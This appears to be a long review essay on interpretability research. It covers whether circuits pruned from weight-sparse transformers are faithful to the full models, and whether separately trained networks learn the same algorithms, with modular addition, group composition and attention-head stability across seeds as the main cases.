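A replacement doesn't explain the model it replaces. Even if Steerling-8B and a deployed dense model give the same answer, we can't reliably use the concepts behind Steerling-8B's answer to explain the dense model's, for the reason Rudin gave about COMPAS. Supporters of replacement can accept this, because they want to stop relying on opaque models rather than understand them.

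That aim requires replacements people are willing to use. In June, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform built on Steerling-8B, but only as an invitation-only research preview. A model of this size could take over some narrow tasks where an explanation is worth a loss of accuracy. It can't yet do the work people give to frontier models, and weight-sparse models are much further from doing so because they are so expensive to train.

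Besides performance, commercial incentives are a barrier. Rudin pointed out that companies profit from keeping their models opaque, since a customer who can read a three-rule model has no reason to pay for each prediction. She saw policy as the only way around this.

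## Do the extracted circuits describe the sparse model itself?

People learn about a weight-sparse model mainly from the circuits they extract from it. If a circuit misdescribes the sparse model, finding the same pattern in a dense model would be luck, and failing to find it would prove nothing. We therefore need to check that the circuits are faithful before comparing the two kinds of model. A faithful circuit gives the same answers as the full model and computes them in the same way.

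Jacob Drori tested this in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication he published in February 2026 as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. He trained two-layer models on SimpleStories, a collection of stories in plain English. One model was dense and three were sparse, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. He then pruned them on three tasks:

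- choosing "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach,"
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first name in a prompt such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged"
- choosing a question mark or a full stop at the end of a short sentence

The original paper's main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller.

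The circuits also looked easy to interpret. In the circuit for question marks, an attention head attends more strongly to earlier words and reads a value channel that is positive on words like "do" and "why" and negative on pronouns. The total is therefore positive for "do you" and negative for "you do", so the head detects questions from word order. However, Drori inferred this mechanism from activations in the pruned model, and he also showed that these can differ from activations in the full model.

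### Four signs of unfaithful circuits

He first pruned a model on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". No model trained on stories would write this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a probability of about 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

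Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit is larger, but 30 nodes is still very few. Pruning can succeed partly because there are so many possible circuits. Counting nodes as Gao and colleagues do, a two-layer model with 1,024 residual channels has roughly 20,000 nodes, and there are more than 10⁹⁰ ways to choose 30 of them. The model already has to distinguish male from female names, so pruning presumably only had to find a route from that signal to two arbitrary words. A small circuit that performs well is therefore weak evidence that the circuit describes the model, unless we know how small a circuit the same method would find for a task the model can't do.

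The second problem was a missing attention pattern. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit for "he" and "she" uses this head but none of its query or key channels, so the head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still works because its value channels are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere.

A head that attends evenly across the prompt is prone to the same dilution as the bracket-counting circuit, so someone reading the pruned circuit would expect the model to do worse on long prompts. A head that finds the name wherever it appears would not necessarily have this weakness.

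Third, some nodes had different meanings in the pruned and full models. One was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full one. This change may be fairly harmless, since the node's value is higher for male names in both models and its baseline may simply have shifted. Two other changes are more serious. In the pruned model, one node indicated the gender of the first name and another indicated whether the sentence was a question. In the full model, neither property affected either node's activation at the last token, so the nodes can't have had those functions there.

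The last test used prompts that were not used for pruning. Drori pruned on two-name prompts in which the names always had opposite genders. Such prompts fit two rules equally well, since the pronoun could be chosen to match the first name's gender or to be the opposite of the second's. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

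The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly match the pronoun to the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these gave the correct pronoun near-zero probability on same-gender prompts. They therefore followed a different rule from the full model, and anyone who studied one of them would have misunderstood the model.

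The prompts may be to blame, since no test on them can distinguish two rules that always agree. Adding same-gender prompts would fix this case, but researchers can only fill gaps they notice. The full model may also use the wrong rule to some extent, which would help explain why it does slightly worse on same-gender prompts. Even so, that rule plays only a minor part in the model, so a circuit that contains nothing else misrepresents the model.

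Circuits from dense models have similar trouble with unusual inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their full models. Two of the three failed to behave like the full model.

### The normalisation loophole

A transformer rescales the residual stream to about the same overall size before each layer and before the final matrix. Because of this step, called layer normalisation, pruning can make a few nodes look more important than they are.

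Suppose 50 nodes in the full model each add 0.2 in the direction that favours the correct word, for a total of 10. The rest of the stream has a length of 40 in other directions. The stream's total length is √(10² + 40²), or about 41, so after rescaling to length 1 the correct direction has a strength of 10/41 = 0.24. Suppose pruning then keeps 5 of the 50 nodes, which contribute 1 in total, and deletes nearly everything else, leaving a length of 1 in other directions. The total length is now √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, so the correct direction has a strength of 1/1.4 = 0.71 after rescaling. Pruning has removed nine tenths of the contribution to the correct word, but the model appears more confident because the strength after rescaling has roughly tripled.

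Drori confirmed that the stream was smaller in the pruned models. To keep this from changing the rescaling, he recorded the rescaling factors in the full model and used them in the pruned one. In the example, this would reduce the strength to 1/41, or 0.024, so the circuit would need many more nodes. The real circuits also became much larger.

Fixing the factors did not make the circuits reliably more faithful. The circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the sparse model with 3,072 residual channels, but worse in the one with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggested that luck might be involved, because he tuned the pruning settings once for each model and reused them in all 100 runs.

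### How far the criticism reaches

Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average. He chose zero because it usually gave much smaller circuits. He now thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the circuits would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching "he" or "she" to a name. A commenter on his post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, so the effect seems to depend on the model or the task.

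Zeroing probably also makes the normalisation loophole worse, since it shrinks the residual stream more than substituting averages does. But the loophole remains even with averages, and Gao and colleagues add a similar one by fitting a scale to the pruned model's final scores, which can amplify weak evidence just as normalisation does.

Drori writes that his results are evidence against the pruning method but provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. A sparse model may still be easier to understand than a dense one, even if the pruning method sometimes extracts circuits that describe it incorrectly. He proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

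Drori also didn't examine the circuits that OpenAI's researchers traced by hand, and some of those have support that doesn't depend on pruning. The bracket-counting circuit is the best example. Like Drori's pronoun circuit, it includes a head that attends evenly to every token, a pattern that pruning can create by accident. But the circuit also implies that the model will fail on long lists, and that failure appeared in the unpruned model too. The account of how a model tracks a variable's type depends more on the pruned circuit, so Drori's results give more reason to doubt it.

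### Stricter tests

Gao and colleagues acknowledged before the replication that their circuits were not fully faithful. They would prefer to use causal scrubbing, a stricter test that other researchers proposed in 2022. Under this test, if two activations mean the same thing according to an explanation, swapping them must not affect performance. In the string-closing circuit, for example, the signal from one double quote should work in place of the signal from another. If a node is irrelevant according to the explanation, replacing its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text must not affect performance either.

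Gao and colleagues report that their circuits meet the first requirement on some tasks but not in general. Averaging is a weaker version of the second requirement. In early experiments, they found that even the second requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than averaging.

For example, suppose 1,000 nodes judged irrelevant each add 0.1 or −0.1 to the score for the correct word, at random. On ordinary text, their sum typically varies by about 3 in either direction (0.1 × √1,000), which could easily swamp the circuit's own signal. The full model includes this variation, but fixing every node at its average of zero removes it.

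Gao and colleagues nevertheless consider averaging reasonable. They argue that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. This is probably true of nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches an enormous number of combinations for one that performs well, so it can find the rare ones that help. This happened in the nonsense task, at least with zeros in place of averages.

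Another commenter on Drori's post suggested that deleting nodes can create an ability the full model lacks because pruning selects important nodes whose effects cancel in just the right way. Suppose three nodes add 1, 4 and −5 to the score for some word. In the full model, the total is zero, so the model doesn't favor the word. If pruning deletes the third node, the total is 5 and the model predicts the word by a wide margin.

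The commenter's remedy is to stop deleting everything outside the circuit at once. Pruning still chooses the nodes to keep, but a second optimisation procedure, the adversary, chooses which of the others to switch off. It tries to make the loss as high as possible. If C is the circuit and S is the set of nodes the adversary switches off, pruning would look for the C that minimises

max over S of L_task(C, S) + λ · |C|

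where |C| is the number of nodes kept. In the example, the adversary would leave the third node on, the total would return to zero, and the circuit would fail. A simpler version switches off random subsets. The commenter recommends making the adversary use one choice of S for a whole batch of prompts. Otherwise it could exploit random noise and break faithful circuits too.

This would rule out the nonsense circuit, because the adversary can always leave every node on, and the full model gets that task wrong. For the same reason, it should remove the need to fix the normalisation factors. It might also catch the missing attention pattern, by restoring value channels that carry information from other words while leaving the queries and keys off. But it wouldn't necessarily catch the circuits that follow the wrong gender rule. The two rules give the same answer on opposite-gender prompts, so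 restoring parts of the right one may not raise the loss. Catching those circuits would require more varied prompts.

The value that replaces a deleted node also matters in dense models. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace each deleted component with the constant that makes the remaining model perform best. They report smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods, and regard their choice of constant as canonical in a certain sense. After Drori's results, smaller circuits with lower loss no longer look like a clear improvement, since a helpful constant can also account for some of the performance. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in one experiment on pretrained language models, replacing neurons with zeros and replacing them with values resampled from other inputs gave results that disagreed completely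 about the same neurons.

Measuring faithfulness by what the full model needs is difficult too. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when he removed each one, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he tested scored poorly. But he often couldn't make sense of the missing nodes' activations, and he suspects that many only keep the residual stream within its usual range, which a constant could also do. A circuit that included them might score better without explaining any more.

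### Reading single weights in the intact model

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, July 2026) avoids the problems of pruning by removing one weight at a time and leaving the rest of the model alone. Pruning may select a large set of deletions whose effects cancel out, which can't happen when only one weight is missing.

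For each weight, they measured how much setting it to zero changed the model's prediction at every token. They gave the passages with the largest changes to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at where the weight matters. For example, a function might return "true" wherever the current token is `import` or `from`.

They then scored each guess f in two ways. Let CE₀ be the model's normal loss, CE_∅ its loss without the weight, and CE_f its loss when the weight is present only where f is true. The recovery is

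recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

A recovery of 1 means having the weight only where f is true is as good as having it everywhere. The inverse is the same quantity with the weight present only where f is false, and it should be close to 0. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions.

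The `import` example comes from OpenAI's Python model, where removing that weight raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring the weight only at `import` and `from` removed the whole increase, and restoring it only at the other positions removed none of it, so the function that is true at those two tokens scored about 1. A function that is true at a random 40% of positions would score about 0.4.

With 100 guesses per weight, some will fit one text by chance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored each chosen function again on ten new pieces of text and counted a weight only if its average was reliably high. This made a large difference to the pass rates:

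| Model | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Python model, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories model, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Stories model, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the results of the looser test. The stricter test lowers every rate but widens the gap between Drori's two stories models from about twofold to sixfold. The gap also appears among weights with similar effects on the loss, so it doesn't arise only because each weight in a dense model matters less.

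Some of the weights belong to the string-closing circuit. The weight from channel 207 to the circuit's double-quote neuron scored 0.99, and the weight from channel 205 to its single-quote neuron scored 0.98. Both weights' descriptions referred to the correct type of quote. These results are evidence that the circuit's first steps occur in the intact model, although other weights into the same two neurons scored as low as 0.00 and 0.34.

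The study also found details that describing a neuron as a whole would miss. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered", also has weights that lower its activation on "thought" and "believed".

However, the test shows where a weight matters but not what it does there. Knowing that a weight matters at `import` doesn't tell us which later step uses it or how it changes the prediction. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge this, and add that short functions over nearby tokens can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". A more expressive set of functions might explain more weights. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token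 and 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens. The choice of language model also changed the rates, by up to 30 percentage points, though sparse models always did better.

The claim that most parameters in sparse models have an explanation includes the zeros, which make up about 99% of the Python model's weights. About 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

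Several circuits in the same network may pass the same test equally well. The explanation is then not identifiable, which means the evidence doesn't favor one circuit over the others.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a tiny example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes A and B, and its output is 1 if either node is 1. Node A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does node B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help to choose between them. Intervening on the full network shows that each circuit is incomplete. When the input is 0, setting either node to 1 changes the output to 1, so the right account includes both nodes.

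Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in networks small enough for them to check every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

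The different interpretations of a network are often different algorithms. For example, one can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, while another can check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

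It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, up to about four, and a language model does a vast number of things with the same weights. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might shrink in larger models, but think anyone who expects this should have to show it. They also note that several explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control the network. That isn't enough for our purposes, because whether two networks share an algorithm depends on which algorithm each one has.

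Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the same task in GPT-2, a dense model. Their main task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found one circuit by pruning edges, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. Each circuit got every example right with all other edges set to zero. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined.

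They describe this overlap as close to chance. By their figures, two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the actual overlap was about double that, even though the search penalized overlap. They also ran the search 20 times without the penalty, and 20 edges appeared in every circuit. Random circuits from 20 runs would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20.

There may therefore be a small common core. By intersecting circuits, Chen and colleagues found an 11-edge circuit that was still over 90% accurate on its own, and then a three-edge circuit that was 87% accurate. They argue that even this core isn't essential, because removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy above 99%. But removing any two cut it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. The three edges form a chain, so removing one should disable it as completely as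 removing two. The model must therefore also use these edges in other ways, and the three-edge circuit can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the variety probably comes from the loose standard that also affected Drori's circuits. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with another pruning method, using two goals. When circuits only had to get the task right, the least similar pair shared 6% of their edges. When circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure was 34%. They think the second goal makes circuits look more stable by keeping edges that have little to do with the task. But requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour also rules out more incorrect circuits, so at least part of the improvement could be real. The model's confidence also seems to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that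 alternative groups of neurons were common when a language model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

A weight-sparse model has fewer connections from which to build alternative circuits, but Drori's 77 circuits show that alternatives still exist. All 77 came from one model and one set of prompts, yet they differed in which name they matched the pronoun to. Researchers should therefore extract several circuits from each model before comparing a sparse circuit with a dense one, so that they know how much circuits from the same network differ.

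## Do separately trained networks find the same algorithm?

When a sparse and a dense model have different circuits, sparsity may not be the reason. Two dense networks of the same design can also have different circuits, because they start from different random weights. We need to know how much dense networks differ from each other before we can attribute a difference to sparsity.

Small mathematical tasks suit this question because researchers can work out possible algorithms in advance and test every input. The most studied is modular addition, where 10 + 3 = 1 if the modulus is 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to add with a modulus of 113. The transformer represented numbers as sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies, so researchers call this a Fourier solution.

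### The clock algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock. For a modulus p and a whole number k, the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle:

(cos wa, sin wa)

It then combines the points for a and b using two identities:

- cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
- sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

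Each possible answer c gets the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest, at 1, for the right answer.

For 10 + 3 with a modulus of 12 and k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°, so the answer is 1. The neighbouring answers 0 and 2 each score 0.87, and 7 scores −1.

These identities multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. An attention layer can do this because it multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the input.

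With a larger modulus, one circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. If p = 59 and k = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.994, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 17, an answer off by one scores only −0.24, but one off by seven scores 0.994, because 17 × 7 is one more than 2 × 59. Networks therefore use several circles and add up the scores. The answer off by seven scores −0.62 at frequency 3 and 0.19 at frequency 44, so its total across the three circles is 0.56, compared with 3 for the right answer.

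### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some used standard attention, and others used constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input. The transformers with constant attention learned a different method, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates.

To see what the average contains, let m be the mean of a and b and let d be half their difference, so a = m + d and b = m − d. Expanding cos w(m + d) + cos w(m − d) gives 2 cos wm · cos wd, because the sine terms cancel. The same steps work for the sines, so the average of the two points is

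cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This point lies inside the circle, on a line through the center at half the answer's angle. For 10 and 3, the point is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, which again means 1.

The doubling needs only absolute values, each of which two ReLU neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t for any angle t. Applied to 10 and 3, this approximation and a matching one for the sine give an angle of about 27°, which is still closest to the angle for 1. Trained networks use a more complicated version. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing the MLP's output for every input, but did not explain how the MLP does it.

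The final score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are, and it can be zero. On the 12-hour circle, 1 is at (0.87, 0.5) and 7 is directly opposite, at (−0.87, −0.5), so their average is (0, 0). The average of 2 and 8 is also (0, 0), so the average can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The clock can distinguish them because it adds angles. For 1 and 7, 30° + 210° = 240°, which is the position of 8.

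With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but the signal still nearly vanishes for some pairs. For numbers that differ by 26, the first factor is 0.03 at frequency 17. Other circles compensate, because the factor for the same pairs is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44.

Those three frequencies come from one of Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention networks. When they kept only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%. A network with standard attention was 100% accurate with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on the difference between a and b.

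### Which designs led to which algorithm

These failures are consistent with the pizza algorithm, and so are the constant-attention network's scores. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in those scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify many networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two inputs' embeddings. It should be close to 1 for the pizza, which treats both inputs alike, and lower for the clock. It was 0.99 in the constant-attention example and 0.33 in the standard one. Distance irrelevance is low when the score of the right answer depends on the difference between a and b, as the pizza formula implies. It was 0.17 in the constant-attention example and 0.85 in the standard one.

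They then mixed the two designs. If M is a head's normal attention matrix and J is a matrix of ones, the mixed head uses

αM + (1 − α)J

where α runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (standard attention). Among one-layer networks with circular embeddings, those with low α mostly learned the pizza and those with high α mostly learned the clock. In wider networks, α had to be higher before the clock took over. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

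All these networks had the same task and reached perfect validation accuracy. If the classification is right, a design choice that made multiplication harder changed the algorithm to one that doesn't need multiplication, as the inductive-bias argument predicts.

However, the comparison leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Other networks placed the numbers along a line or on more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work. The circle is common, but these figures suggest it depends heavily on how researchers set up and train their networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) makes a stronger claim, calling the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

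### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer learn the same algorithm after all. Their starting point is what each neuron in the first MLP layer receives before the ReLU. In both designs, this is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed offsets for that neuron.

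The clock algorithm requires neurons whose input is cos w(a + b), but no sum of this kind, a function of a plus a function of b, can equal that. For any such sum N(a, b), N(0, 0) + N(6, 6) must equal N(0, 6) + N(6, 0), because both sides contain the same four terms. On the 12-hour circle, however, cos w(a + b) gives 1 + 1 = 2 on the left and −1 − 1 = −2 on the right. If the two offsets are equal, the neuron's input depends only on cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average.

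Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had released. In each network, two directions explained over 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons that shared a frequency. Plotted along those directions, these inputs formed a disc in both networks, as expected for the pizza algorithm. The researchers also trained hundreds of new networks and compared how closely the offsets matched. On a statistical measure of distance, the two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while either was 0.17 to 0.21 from a network that receives the two embeddings side by side. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

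This is strong evidence that the first MLP layer receives much the same input in both designs, though the designs still differ. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied Zhong's gradient measure to their own networks, the two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart, more than half the distance between the most dissimilar pair of designs (1.35). Their statement that the two are "very close to each other under all metrics" is therefore too strong. They also found that a few neurons in the standard transformers receive an extra term that depends on a + b, so standard attention does a little of the clock's multiplication. The original split into two algorithms looks more like a difference of degree.

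The network that receives the embeddings side by side is harder to fit into a single account. Its neurons mostly have unequal offsets, so it keeps the positions of both numbers instead of only their average, and its signal doesn't fade for opposite pairs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same solution, because every network maps two positions on a circle to a third and the average is a simplified version of the two positions. But any network that adds correctly on circles maps two positions to a third. If an algorithm consists of intermediate variables and steps, a network that keeps both positions uses a different algorithm from one that keeps only their average, and the two algorithms have different weak points. So the choice between adding and concatenating the inputs affected the algorithm, as the choice between two kinds of attention did.

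#### A more abstract description

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* looks for agreement between networks at a more abstract level. It compares what networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first fact allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number is 10.

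Circles narrow down the answer in a similar way, although 59 is prime, so the theorem itself doesn't help. At frequency 17, the highest-scoring candidates are the right answer and the numbers 7 or 14 away from it. At frequency 3, they are the right answer and the numbers 20 or 40 away. The paper calls each of these sets an approximate coset. Adding the scores from all the circles picks out the answer that belongs to every set.

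The researchers found this pattern in transformers with both kinds of attention and in networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the networks without attention, they could replace every neuron's input with fitted waves and keep 100% test accuracy. They also proved that the number of frequencies needed for one answer to score clearly higher than the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, raising the modulus from 59 to 5,900 roughly doubles the number of frequencies needed.

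At this level of description, the networks use the same algorithm, but the description leaves out things we might want to predict, such as which pairs of inputs give a weak signal. It also covers networks of very different sizes. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses every available frequency, which means 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a learned embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and the researchers say they don't know why.

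Later papers differ in how they describe the algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) presents the clock and the pizza as distinct algorithms and notes the proposal to unify them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still describes the standard transformer as using the clock.

### Combining permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, a larger version of the permutation task that Liu and colleagues gave their locality-trained network. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups:

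1. Represent each input as a matrix, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining the operations.
2. Multiply the matrices for a and b.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and use the sum of the diagonal entries as the score.

If c is the correct answer, the last step gives the identity matrix, which has the highest diagonal sum. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by an angle θ has a diagonal sum of 2 cos θ. The score is therefore 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the clock algorithm's score.

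A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices. Those that can't be broken down into smaller matrices are called its irreducible representations. In modular addition, each corresponds to a frequency. The group of reorderings of five objects has six besides a trivial one, and the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two of them. One was +1 for reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number, which narrows 120 possible answers to 60. The other used 4-by-4 matrices. Together, the two explained 85% of the variance in the network's scores, and keeping only that part of the scores cut the test loss by 70%.

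When Chughtai and colleagues changed the seed or the training settings, the networks still seemed to use this algorithm, but they varied in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. The researchers distinguish strong universality, in which similar networks learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which networks follow common principles but fill in the details somewhat arbitrarily. They regard their results as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

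Others dispute even the shared algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* recounts that Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and concluded that the networks use exact cosets. One coset is the set of all reorderings that put the first object third. If several neurons each respond to a different coset, the answer is whatever those cosets have in common. The two teams may have described much the same computation in different ways.

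Newer theory explains some of the variation. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove that a certain type of two-layer network, started from very small weights, learns one irreducible representation at a time. The order depends on how prominent each one is in the numbers used to encode the inputs. In the standard encoding for modular addition, a list of zeros with a single 1, every frequency is equally prominent, which would explain why the choice varies with the seed. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also analyses training on arbitrary finite groups, but the training set includes every pair of inputs, leaving none to test generalisation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the choice of representations as an open problem.

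Marchetti and colleagues also show that networks with different designs can use the same basic features but take different steps. To combine eight elements at once, a two-layer network needs a width on the order of 2⁸, or 256. They construct a recurrent network that combines the elements one at a time, and a deeper network that combines neighbouring pairs in three rounds. Unlike the deeper network, the recurrent one computes the product of the first three elements along the way. A direct sum and a tree of partial sums differ in the same kind of way.

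### Language models with different seeds

Nobody has a list of the algorithms a language model might use, so researchers usually compare parts of different models. The best-known circuit they compare involves the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later. One head first copies each token into the next position. The induction head then finds the position after the earlier "Ada" and copies the token there, "Lovelace". Any pair of heads that does this fits the description, so two models can both have induction heads even if those heads are in different places and have very different weights.

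Work from 2024 found that networks are more similar in their algorithms than in their components. Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported that only a small share of neurons recur in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Curt Tigges and colleagues found circuits that kept the same algorithm even when the attention heads implementing it changed.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues ran a much larger test on attention heads in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026). They trained 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers, using 50 seeds for most and 5 for the largest, which had 124 million parameters. For each head, they recorded how it distributed its attention on 100 prompts, then found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other models. The head's stability score is the average of those similarities, where 1 is a perfect match.

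The middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models and on longer prompts. In one eight-layer model, stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Unstable heads also tended to matter more in later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy.

The high scores in early layers may be weak evidence that the models share specialised circuits. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while middle heads are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer attended evenly to every token in every model, each would have a perfect match in the other models whether or not they shared a specialised circuit. Low scores are also ambiguous, because two heads in one model may share a job that a single head does in another, and because attention patterns show where a head reads from but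 not what it copies.

The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads. This would make sense if the models compute similar intermediate variables but split the computation differently among their heads. But the measure compares the overall arrangement of activations, so it doesn't show that later layers use those activations in the same way.

Adding a form of weight decay also made attention heads much more stable in the deeper models, and it hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

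Even the outputs of separately trained models don't always converge. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions differed between models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the predictions became more similar, but then they diverged. Larger models later converged again, while smaller ones never did. Predictions were more similar for common tokens and for function words such as "the" than for rare tokens and content words.

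*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also found that four small models were strikingly alike in their large-scale internal structure but differed in the details. The researchers did not trace these differences to a cause.

### From dense networks to sparse ones

Almost all of these studies compare dense networks with each other, so they are only indirect evidence about sparse models. The closest parallels to comparing a sparse network with a dense one are the experiments that changed the network's design, such as the type of attention or the way the inputs enter the network. These experiments suggest that some design choices change the algorithm and others mostly change the details, but the researchers who ran them still disagree about which choices change the algorithm.

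In the group tasks, a sparse network could add using frequencies 3 and 17 while a dense one uses 5 and 20. The two would represent numbers on different circles but follow the same steps. If weak universality generally holds, failing to find a sparse model's exact circuit in a dense model is poor evidence that their algorithms differ. Researchers would first have to describe the circuit's family, then check whether the dense model contains another member of it.

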